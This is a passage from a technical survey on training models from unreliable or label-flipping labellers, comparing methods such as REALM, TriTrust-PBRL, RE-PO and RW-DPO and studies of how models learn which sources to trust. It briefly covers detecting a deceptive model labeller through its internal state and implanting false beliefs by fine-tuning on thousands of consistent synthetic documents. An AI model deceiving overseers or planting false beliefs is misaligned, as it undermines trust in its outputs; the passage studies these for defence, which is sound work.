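Selected labels did as well as correct ones in five of the eight knowledge settings, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. With the smallest Qwen3 model as the teacher, 98% of the selected knowledge labels were right, although the teacher answered only about half of the test questions correctly.

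The benefit of selecting labels varies a lot. For OLMo2-13B, weak labels chosen at random gave 12% of the improvement from correct labels, while selected labels gave 96%. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, labels chosen at random gave 73%, even though the weak model solved fewer than 5% of the test problems, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing good labels.

Keeping only the labels on which two weak models agreed worked less well. It gave OLMo2-13B 39% of the possible improvement, perhaps because the two models made some of the same errors.

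A trust function has limits as a defence against a deceptive labeller. It needs access to the labeller's internal state, so it can't grade human workers or a model the developer can use only through a company's interface. It became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The weak models also gave wrong answers by mistake, not to deceive. A trust function trained on a deceptive model's answers could learn which internal patterns accompany its lies, but only if the model also lies on the questions with known answers.

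*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach with less labelled data. One model writes worked solutions to a few problems with known answers, and a second model learns from these to judge whether a solution is right. The second model then judges solutions to a large set of unlabelled problems, and the first model trains further on the solutions judged with most confidence.

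### Spending a small checking budget

Checking which side of 50% a labeller's accuracy is on usually takes far fewer trusted labels than measuring the accuracy itself. A majority of five checked answers puts C on the wrong side less than 1% of the time, while measuring an unknown accuracy to within ten percentage points can take about 100 checks. A developer whose labellers answer enough of the same questions can therefore use their agreement to estimate how far each one's accuracy is from 50%, and save the trusted labels for finding out which side it is on. Labellers close to 50% take more checks to classify. One with an accuracy of 40% needs about 65 before the risk of a mistake falls to 5%. But their labels carry so little information that discounting them loses almost nothing.

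A trusted label is also more informative on a question where the labellers disagree. For A, B and C, the pattern of agreement leaves two explanations, either that C flips or that A and B do. Suppose the developer looks up the answer to a question on which A and B agree and C disagrees. A and B are right with probability 99.7% under the first explanation and 0.3% under the second, so the answer changes the odds by a factor of 324. On a question where all three agree, the factor is only 4. Even if the developer initially thought the second explanation four times as likely, finding A and B right on one question where C disagrees would make the first 81 times as likely as the second. This check also settles which of the three labellers flip, and in a large crowd with two opposed camps it would settle this for every member of both.

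That factor assumes that A and B err independently. If B only copied A, it would be 81 instead of 324. If the labellers' accuracies varied by topic, a check on one topic would reveal little about their accuracy on another. Spreading several checks over different subjects and including some randomly chosen questions is safer. Steinhardt and colleagues leave open how much a manager could save in general by choosing questions based on earlier ratings.

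Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after all the workers have finished, so that no worker's answers can depend on the manager's ratings. They prefer this to a fixed set of test questions with known answers, partly because tasks such as translation have many equally good answers. Choosing the checks afterwards also helps because a labeller who recognises test questions can answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

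When labellers share no questions, one check can't show whether several of them are lying. The developer has to test each labeller separately and should start with those who supply the most labels. In the pool where C supplies half of the labels and A and B a quarter each, two or three checks on C are enough to find the labeller who makes source-blind training learn the reversed answer.

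## Training with a trust value for each labeller

A developer who has caught C with a few checks can set the weight of C's labels by hand. Training can also learn this weight. Each labeller gets a trust value, a number that sets how far that labeller's labels move the model, and training adjusts it together with the model's parameters. Unlike Dawid–Skene, this works even when each question has a single label, because training compares the label with the model's prediction. The method needs only the labeller's name on each example.

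### Knowledge or a guess

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use trust values to fine-tune language models on questions with K possible answers. Their method, also called REALM, assumes that a labeller either gives the answer the model would give or picks one at random:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the labeller's trust value, which lies between 0 and 1, and P_model is the probability the model gives to the labeller's answer. The loss is the sum of −log P(label) over all labels. If every β is 1, this is the ordinary loss of source-blind training. The training data does not indicate which answers are right. After training, the developer discards the trust values and keeps the model.

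Each label pushes on the model with its ordinary force multiplied by

β × P_model(label) / P(label)

which is the probability that the label came from knowledge and not from a guess. On a yes/no question, a label from a labeller with β = 0.8 keeps 88% of its force if the model finds it 90% likely, and 44% if the model finds it 10% likely. With β = 0.1, the figures are 17% and 2%. The factor never falls below zero, so REALM can discount a labeller but can't invert one. Even at β = 0, the formula expects the labeller to be right one time in K, so it has no setting for C, who is right less often than a guesser.

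### Results with real crowds

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets that record each person's answers and also have reference labels. Two contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd workers judged as personal attacks or not in one dataset and as toxic, neutral or healthy in the other. In the third, workers rated sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the fourth, GoEmotions, trained raters named the emotion in Reddit comments. The training data came only from the people who agreed most often and least often with the reference labels, 150 of each for the Wikipedia datasets. The table gives test accuracy for Flan-T5-base, a language model with 250 million weights.

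| Dataset | One label each: plain | One label each: REALM | All labels: plain | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
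| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

REALM helps most when each comment has a single label. With all the labels available, Dawid–Skene comes within two points of REALM on personal attacks. On GoEmotions, where the raters were about equally good, trust values make almost no difference.

An ordinary crowd would probably show smaller gains, because selecting the best and worst workers exaggerates the spread in quality. The worse half of the workers labelling personal attacks agreed with the reference labels only slightly more often than chance, so most of them were guessing rather than systematically flipping labels.

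### One honest labeller against two flippers

A harder test used PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Ghiasvand and colleagues gave each question one label from one of three simulated labellers. The labellers were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, so only 36.7% of the training labels were right.

| Model | Plain training | REALM | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small (80 million weights) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
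| Flan-T5-base (250 million) | 46.3 | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| Flan-T5-large (780 million) | 26.3 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

With two options, a labeller who is right 10% of the time is a flipper like C, though Ghiasvand and colleagues call the two bad labellers "near-random". Under plain training, the large model learned the reversed answers and was wrong on 73.7% of the test questions, almost as often as the model trained on clean labels was right. The small model hardly learned the task, whichever labels it was trained on.

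REALM brought the large model within 1.3 points of training on clean labels. Inverting the flippers' labels could therefore have added little here, even though those labels made up two-thirds of the data. A model that already has most of its abilities may need few labels to learn a task like this, in which case discounting a flipper loses information the model doesn't need.

Labellers with the same three accuracies do much less harm on questions with more options. With four options and errors spread evenly, 36.7% of the labels are right and each wrong answer gets about 21%, so the right answer is still the most common label. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, the large model scored 61.4% with plain training, 69.7% with REALM and 71.6% with clean labels. In the experiments with evenly spread errors, PIQA was the only one of the five question sets where the bad labellers could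 reverse the model's answers.

### Why the honest minority won

The labels alone don't favour the honest labeller. Because REALM can't invert a labeller's answers, it can fit the PIQA data in two ways. The model can learn the right answers, trust the honest labeller and treat the two flippers as guessers, or it can learn the reversed answers, trust the flippers and treat the honest labeller as a guesser. With a perfect fit, the average loss per label is about 0.57 for the right answers and 0.45 for the reversed ones, because the reversed answers account for two labellers instead of one. Minimising the loss completely would therefore have led to the wrong solution.

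The most likely reason is that Flan-T5 had already been fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks, possibly including PIQA. REALM raises a labeller's β when the model gives the label a probability above 1/K and lowers it otherwise. If the model starts slightly better than chance, its predictions match the honest labeller's labels more often than the flippers', so the honest labeller's β rises and the flippers' β values fall. Meanwhile, the flippers' more numerous labels push the model's weights toward the reversed answers. The outcome depends on which change happens faster.

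The trust values have their own learning rate, and its effect fits this explanation. With a rate of 0.5, the base model scored 65.7% on PIQA. With rates of 0.1 or lower, it scored about 40%, presumably because it had learned the flipped labels before the trust values could change. Adding flippers also lowered the score. With one honest labeller and four flippers, the base model scored 54.3%, and with nine flippers it scored 43.6%.

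Dawid–Skene is a useful comparison because it doesn't take the questions as input and so can't use the model's knowledge. With all three labellers answering every question, the base model scored 64.8% when trained with REALM and 35.1% when trained on Dawid–Skene's labels. The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as one would expect if the two methods had reached opposite solutions.

None of this tests the explanation directly. A direct test would use invented facts, which the model can't already know. If prior knowledge did decide the outcome, REALM can protect a model from a majority of flippers on subjects it already partly understands, but not on new ones. The developer also has to choose the learning rate. Without some labels known to be right, the developer couldn't tell from the training data that a rate of 0.1 had produced the reversed answers.

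### "Systematic" errors that were often right

One result looks inconsistent with the others. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested "systematic" errors, in which each labeller replaces the right answer according to a fixed rule. With the same three accuracies, the large model scored 75.6% on PIQA after plain training, instead of 26.3%.

The rule in the paper's appendix explains the difference. If the right answer is number t on a list of K options, labeller i's errors all go to answer (t + i + 1) mod K, which is i + 1 places down the list, returning to the top after the last answer. With two options, moving two places leads back to the right answer. If the numbering of labellers starts at 0, this happens to the second labeller, whose "errors" are all correct. The three labellers are then right 90%, 100% and 10% of the time, and two-thirds of the pool is right. The scores support this reading,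 because for the base and large models they are identical to two decimal places whether the second labeller's nominal accuracy is 10%, 50% or 90%.

With three options, the same thing happens to the third labeller, which affects PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. With the large model, REALM's average lead over plain training was 17.3 points when errors were evenly spread and 4.8 when they were systematic. The lead shrank mainly because many of the supposedly wrong labels were right. PIQA and PubMedQA account for 12.2 of the 12.5 points lost, and REALM kept most of its lead on the sets with four or five options, where the rule always gives a wrong answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest instead that a fixed rule partly hides who is reliable.

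A single trust value also can't describe a labeller who is good at one task and bad at another. Ghiasvand and colleagues give each labeller a separate trust value for each task when training on several tasks at once. When each of three labellers was reliable on only one of three question sets, separate values raised the large model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for clean labels. This method requires the developer to know which task each question belongs to.

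### Trust values below zero

Hosseini and colleagues, whose simulated robots learn from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, let the trust value go below zero, so that their method, TriTrust-PBRL, can invert. If ΔR is the learned score, or reward, of the first stretch minus that of the second, and α is the labeller's trust value, then

P(labeller prefers the first) = σ(α × ΔR)

Training adjusts α by following the slope of the loss,

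slope = Σ (σ(α × ΔR) − y) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the labeller preferred the first stretch and 0 otherwise. Take a pair with ΔR = 1 and a labeller whose trust value is still zero, so that σ(α × ΔR) = 0.5. If the labeller prefers the first stretch, the slope is −0.5 and training raises α. If the labeller prefers the second, the slope is +0.5 and training lowers α. A flipper's labels mostly have the second effect, so the flipper's trust value becomes negative.

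The labels of a labeller who guesses cancel out on average. If a guesser's trust value α has risen to 1 and ΔR is 1, σ(α × ΔR) is 0.73 while y averages 0.5, so the average slope is +0.23 and training moves α back toward zero. Each label's effect on the reward is proportional to α, so a negative trust value reverses that effect.

This assumes that ΔR has the right sign. If its sign is wrong, the same slopes lower the trust values of honest labellers and raise those of flippers, because the sign ambiguity applies here too. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with zero reward everywhere and equal trust in every labeller, so the first step weights all labels equally and moves the reward in the direction the majority favours. Once the reward carries some information, the trust values separate and reinforce that direction.

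They tested this with an invented reward and four simulated labellers, each of whom compared 256 pairs that no other labeller saw. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

| Labellers | Reward starts at large random values | Reward starts at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 guesser | 18% | 100% |
| 3 honest, 1 flipper | 36% | 100% |
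| 1 honest, 3 flippers | 62.5% | 0% |

Large random starting values give the reward a direction before the labels have any effect, and the trust values then adapt to that direction. Moderate starting values did little harm. With ten labellers, Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 mixtures of honest labellers, guessers and flippers. Starting from zero, the method learned the right sign in about 99% of runs when honest labellers outnumbered flippers, and in about half when the numbers were equal. It learned the wrong sign when flippers were in the majority. Guessers mattered little except when the other two groups were nearly equal in number.

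TriTrust-PBRL inverts a labeller's answers only if the labeller flips them consistently. When a simulated adversary reversed a random half of its answers, its trust value settled near zero, and when it reversed a quarter, the value was slightly positive.

### Teaching simulated robots

In the robot experiments, three honest labellers and one flipper compared separate sets of pairs, and the robots learned to maximise the resulting reward. On Sweep-Into, a task for a robot arm, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE, which ignores who gave each label, stayed near zero. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best competitor 570. The gaps narrowed when a guesser replaced the flipper. The comparison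 with RIME is somewhat unfair because RIME was designed to catch scattered errors, not a labeller who always flips.

A flipper can be more useful than a guesser when labels are scarce. On Walker-Walk, another movement task, Hosseini and colleagues had two honest labellers, two guessers and one flipper supply 500 comparisons in total. The robot scored 533, compared with 263 when a third guesser replaced the flipper. Including a flipper gave the better result in three of the four tests of this kind, as expected given that its labels carry information. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

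The basic formula does not work this well on its own. Hosseini and colleagues rescale the trust values so that the largest has size 1, which keeps the reward learning at a steady pace, and they reduce the influence of labellers whose trust is close to zero. On Walker-Walk, rescaling alone levelled off at a score of about 550 because guessers still had too much influence, while the full method reached about 950.

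### Flipped preferences in language models

Many developers fine-tune language models on preference labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original model. The margin d is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other answer, and the label's probability under the model is p = σ(d). The loss is −log p, so DPO treats every label as correct.

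A formula from before the era of large language models allows for flips. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items such as documents from the comparisons of crowd workers. In their model, Crowd-BT, each worker reports the true preference with probability η and its opposite otherwise:

P(label) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

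A worker with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5, P(label) is always one half, so the worker's labels have no effect. At η = 0, the formula inverts every label.

Crowd-BT also limits the damage from a single bad label, because its formula allows for an occasional mistake. On a pair with a gap of 2.2, a flipped label pushes nine times as hard as a correct one under the ordinary loss, but only about 4.6 times as hard under Crowd-BT if the worker has η = 0.9. If the worker has η = 0.1, a flipped label pushes gently in the right direction, just as a correct label from a worker with η = 0.9 would.

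With the signed trust value of Hosseini and colleagues, a labeller's error rate depends on how much the rewards differ. A labeller with α = 1 errs 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. In Crowd-BT, a reversal is equally likely on obvious and close pairs, which better suits a labeller who occasionally misreads the instructions. When Hosseini and colleagues used the Crowd-BT formula in their own system, the system learned more slowly on Walker-Walk, reaching about 850 and later dropping to around 700. However, their simulated labellers erred mostly on close pairs, which favours the signed trust value.

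### One flip rate for the whole dataset

If the developer doesn't know who gave each label, the simplest correction uses one flip rate, ε, for all of them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed such a method, rDPO, in 2024. According to Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, it changes the force of each label from 1 − p to

1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε)

With 20% of labels flipped, the correction adds one third to each label's push toward the answer it favours, even when the label is wrong. This helps because most labels are right. On pairs where one answer is clearly better and the model gives that answer probability s, the average push toward it without the correction is 0.8 × (1 − s) − 0.2 × s = 0.8 − s, so s stops rising at 0.8. The correction adds 0.8/3 − 0.2/3 = 0.2 to the average push, making it 1 − s, which lets s continue toward 1.

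The correction requires the true flip rate and becomes infinite when that rate is 50%. It also treats A's and C's labels alike, so it can't use the difference between them. A developer who knew each labeller's flip rate could apply the formula to each labeller separately. For C, with ε = 0.9, the formula would favour the reverse of C's labels.

### Estimating reliability during fine-tuning

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the Crowd-BT formula with DPO and similar methods, and estimate η for each labeller as training goes on. Like Dawid–Skene, RE-PO alternates between judging the labels and judging the labellers. It first computes the probability that each label is right,

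w = η × p / (η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p))

It then trains the model with weight w on the label and weight 1 − w on the opposite label, and moves the labeller's η toward the average w across that labeller's labels.

Suppose C picks the worse answer nine times in ten, its η starts at 0.75, and the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.8 on every pair. C's wrong labels get w = 0.43 and its right ones get 0.92, so a full update lowers η to 0.48. The next update lowers it to 0.25, and by then RE-PO is inverting C's labels.

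Cao and colleagues write that a w near zero reverses the direction of training. More precisely, a label's push on the margin is w − p, which is negative only if η is below 0.5. RE-PO can therefore reverse the labels of a labeller whose η has fallen below 0.5, but a suspicious label from a trusted labeller still pushes in its original direction, only more weakly. The method also depends on the model being right more often than wrong. If the model in the example preferred the worse answers, C's η would rise.

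RE-PO provably recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct, which is a strong condition. It raised the win rates of two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot replies. These gains show that RE-PO can handle ordinary errors in preference data, but not how it would perform with a labeller like C.

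### Which labels are flipped

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, predicts flips from the comparison itself, without using the labeller's identity. It uses the Crowd-BT formula with a separate flip probability for each pair. A small model estimates this probability from features such as the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and the main model's own margin. When the estimate exceeds 50%, training favours the answer that the label marked as worse.

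In their main experiments they flipped the pairs that a randomly chosen formula rated most likely to be flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 78.9% of test pairs after FA-DPO, 66.6% after the best competing method and 65.0% after DPO. The test suits FA-DPO unusually well because the flips followed the same type of formula that it fits, although it was given only the lengths and so lacked some of the information behind the flips. If a labeller's flips are unrelated to these features, FA-DPO can't predict them.

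Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and give every comparison its own reliability, without using labeller names or predictive features. Their method, RW-DPO, starts from an ordinary DPO fit and keeps each label at full weight unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts it. A penalty discourages lowering a label's weight, but the penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so a label that the prediction strongly contradicts can drop to zero reliability, which inverts the label.

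### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for this kind of detection. Suppose the learner knows the true margin d exactly, and a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. An honest labeller still picks the less preferred answer with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), because the Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency. A flipped label sides with the preferred answer equally often. The best the learner can do is to call a label flipped whenever it contradicts the margin, and its error rate is then

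1 / (1 + e^|d|)

That is 50% for a margin of 0, 27% for 1, 10% for 2.2 and 0.7% for 5. No method can do better from a single label, even with a larger model.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible if all margins are somewhat above ln n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, ln n is about 9.9, so this condition requires odds above 20,000 to 1 on every pair. If a fixed share of the margins stays below some limit as the dataset grows, the chance of finding all the flips falls to zero.

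Knowing who gave each label avoids much of this limit, because evidence about a labeller accumulates across their labels. Suppose a labeller either never flips or always flips, and every pair has a margin of 1. Judging each label separately misjudges 27% of them. Counting how often the labeller contradicts the margin over 25 pairs misjudges the labeller less than 1% of the time, and this one judgement determines whether all their labels are treated as flipped. Knowing the labeller can therefore help more than a better way of detecting single flips, provided that the labeller behaves consistently.

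Experiments with a language model show that single labels provide weak evidence. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on 19,852 comparisons, flipping some of the labels at random. They measured how often an AI judge preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table also includes PLC-DPO, another 2026 method that adjusts each comparison separately.

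| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, but finding the flips can't be the main reason. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones, and mostly gave the flagged labels less weight instead of inverting them. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less hard on labels in general.

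RW-DPO detected flips far better in a simulation where the model had the right form and flips occurred only on pairs with margins of at least 3.5. It flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what the developer has to know and in what they do with a consistent flipper:

| Method | What it needs | What it rates | Treatment of a consistent flipper |
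|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Labellers' names, a fixed list of answers | Each labeller | Discounts |
| TriTrust-PBRL | Labellers' names, more honest labellers than flippers | Each labeller | Inverts |
| Crowd-BT | Labellers' names, a fixed set of items to rank | Each labeller | Inverts |
| rDPO | The true flip rate | The whole dataset | Corrects the average, without singling anyone out |
| RE-PO | Labellers' names, a model that is mostly right | Each labeller and each label | Inverts once η falls below 0.5 |
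| FA-DPO | Features that predict flips | Each label | Inverts labels it predicts to be flipped |
| RW-DPO | A first fit that is mostly right | Each label | Discounts or inverts labels the model contradicts |

In the pool that C dominates, the starting point matters more than the choice of formula, because a first step that treats all labels alike moves the model toward the reversed answers. TriTrust-PBRL, RE-PO and RW-DPO could then all settle on the wrong sign, even though two of the three labellers are honest, unless the model is already accurate enough to counteract that step. Drawing the same number of labels from each labeller in the early steps would make correct labels the majority.

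Chen and colleagues suggest starting every worker at η = 1 and fitting the scores first if the average worker does better than guessing. For worse crowds, they recommend setting each worker's starting η from a few comparisons with known answers. A few such checks on C would be enough to start C's η below one half, so that training inverts C's labels from the first step.

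## Whether ordinary fine-tuning learns which source to trust

Trust values require the developer to change the loss. A simpler option is to leave the loss unchanged and name the labeller in each training example, so that every label from C begins with "According to C". This source mark gives the model the information that source-blind training discards, and the model may learn from the rest of the data how reliable the labels with that mark are.

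A model that reads the labeller's name before predicting the label does best on the usual loss by learning each labeller's habits separately. It gives the right answer a probability of 90% after A's name, 80% after B's and 10% after C's, even if C supplies half of the labels. The developer can then ask every question under A's name. But the loss doesn't determine what the model answers when a question has no name attached, or how it treats a claim that only C has made. Researchers have studied these cases with invented facts, which a model can't already know.

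### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) made up 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached, each of which matched one of the two sources. A source's reliability was the share of these descriptions that it matched. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data and then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which the data included only the two conflicting descriptions.

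| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had therefore learned which source to follow and applied this to chatbots for which it had no evidence. At 75% reliability, it followed TechNews more than 75% of the time, as expected of a model that usually picks the likelier answer. When the sources were equally reliable, an unbiased model would have followed TechNews 50% of the time. GPT-3's 60% may be due to chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots and five training runs, or GPT-3 may have slightly favoured a technology outlet on questions about chatbots.

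The model only had to recall a description, such as that a chatbot replies in German, without acting on it by replying in German. In a separate experiment with accurate descriptions only, GPT-3 acted on the descriptions just 17% of the time, even after training on 300 paraphrases of each, compared with 2% for an untrained model. Berglund and colleagues also ran early tests in which the model had to act on the more reliable source's description, but the results were inconclusive.

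### Tags that earn a reputation

GPT-3 learned about the sources and the test chatbots in the same training run, so the experiment can't show whether a source's reputation changes how a model learns from that source's later statements. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained in two stages to separate learning about a source from learning from its later statements.

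The experiment used 4,000 famous people from a database, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. The training data contained questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living, and separate statements that linked an alias to a name. Each statement began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that had no prior meaning for the model. One tag marked a reliable source, whose statements agreed with the answers to the questions, and the other marked an unreliable source, whose statements didn't.

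| Stage | Tag | Example of a statement | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The second stage introduced new aliases but no questions about them, so the model gained nothing in that stage by treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested how far the model had absorbed each new statement by checking whether it answered questions as if the statement were true. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people.

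The model learned more from new statements tagged reliable than from those tagged unreliable. The difference was small on questions about a person's life and larger on questions about which name an alias stood for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually design special algorithms to find weights from which later training will be most useful, but here ordinary fine-tuning reached such weights without being designed to.

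In the first stage, the model absorbed some of the unreliable source's falsehoods, even though the training questions contradicted them. Its accuracy was slightly lower on aliases with false statements than on aliases with no statement. It also learned to reproduce true and false statements equally well, since their training losses were almost identical, but it used them to different extents when answering questions.

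The model learned to discount the unreliable source rather than invert its labels. Inverting them would have gained it almost nothing, as is true of inverting most wrong answers to open questions.

### When the effect grows or disappears

In the main experiment, statements with the reliable tag were always true and those with the unreliable tag were always false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained models on tags that predicted truth less reliably. When the tags were unrelated to whether a statement was true, the model ignored them. As the tags became more predictive, the difference in how the model treated the two tags grew.

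When the tags correctly indicated whether a statement was true in 95% of cases, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence about the particular alias. It absorbed the reliable source's occasional false statements more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though each of these aliases came with five training questions whose answers showed whether the statement was true.

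Other changes to the set-up also mattered:

- **Model size:** Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. Larger models probably do better because they know more about the people involved. A model can't tell that a statement about Socrates is false unless it knows that he didn't live in the UK.
- **Batch size:** The more examples each training step used, the weaker the effect became. It practically disappeared when a step used nearly the whole dataset, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell too.
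- **Word order:** The effect was reliable only when the person's name came last. When the name came before the alias, the model hardly learned the link at all, in line with an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

One result remains unexplained. In the second stage, some statements carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names behind these aliases, the model did better than on aliases with the reliable tag. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount statements with the unreliable tag, and this carried over to some extent to the reliable tag. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

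The effect also appeared in other language models, including LLaMA2-7B, and with a second dataset about books and films. The evidence is weaker for T5-3B, which has a different design and showed no effect in two-stage training on books and films.

The effect also appears without earlier training on ordinary text. A small model trained from scratch on aliases for whole numbers showed a weak but statistically clear effect. When the training data contained enough aliases, an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits did much better on aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable tag. In the number task, more training questions per alias raised the model's accuracy to about 99%, and true statements then made no difference. The model apparently learned to use a source's statements only when it needed them to answer the questions.

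Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy datasets, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were small and artificial. It is still an open question whether models learn how much to trust a source in the same way when its statements are scattered through billions of ordinary documents.

### Three explanations

The first explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. A training step on a statement changes the loss on a related question by approximately

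change in loss ≈ −η × (g_statement · g_question)

where η is the step size and the two g's are the gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the statement also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this on second-stage statements before the model had trained on any of them. Gradients of statements with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those of their questions than gradients of statements with the unreliable tag.

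The formula also implies that if a statement helps with a question, their gradients must be aligned. Measuring the alignment therefore largely restates the effect and does not explain how the first stage produced it. Training in small batches is known to favour weights at which the gradients of different examples agree, which would fit the weaker effect in large batches. But large batches also made the model worse at everything, so that result is hard to interpret.

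A second possibility is selective retrieval, in which the model stores statements from both sources but learns to look up only the reliable ones when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes tried to detect which tag an alias had come with while the model processed a question about that alias. They failed when the training statements had the usual order of tag, alias and name, and succeeded when the alias came first. Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model recalling the tag. In a summary published under the same title, Krasheninnikov calls the retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". It would still be consistent with the results if the model looked only where it stores reliable statements and found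 nothing useful for the other aliases.

Models do keep some other information about how they learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model might use such information to decide between an old claim and a newer one that contradicts it, but the experiments didn't test this.

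The third explanation is that the model learns what the tags mean. After the first stage, the reliable tag might mean something like "is" and the unreliable one "is not", so the model would read an unreliable statement as "qwe is not Curie". To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on second-stage statements alone, with the words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model did better on the "is" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about other facts, such as the country where the person had lived. Krasheninnikov also objects that knowing what a tag means would help a model interpret a statement in its prompt, but doesn't explain why training on the statement should change the model's weights differently depending on the tag. Plain statements that a source is false can fail badly as training data.

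### Reputations from earlier training

The model learned from fine-tuning which random tags were reliable. But a large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about real newspapers, universities and scientists, and might trust a document more because it names a respected source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 25 times as many weights as the main Pythia model. They trained it on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

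They then rewrote the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all such names. The model accepted the false claims equally well from all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the documents somewhat less effective on some tests, but it also made them more generic. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

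This result is compatible with the experiments with tags. All of the documents agreed, so the training data gave no evidence that one source was right and another wrong. None of the versions used a source with a bad reputation. But the result shows that a respectable name adds little when a claim already appears in thousands of consistent documents.

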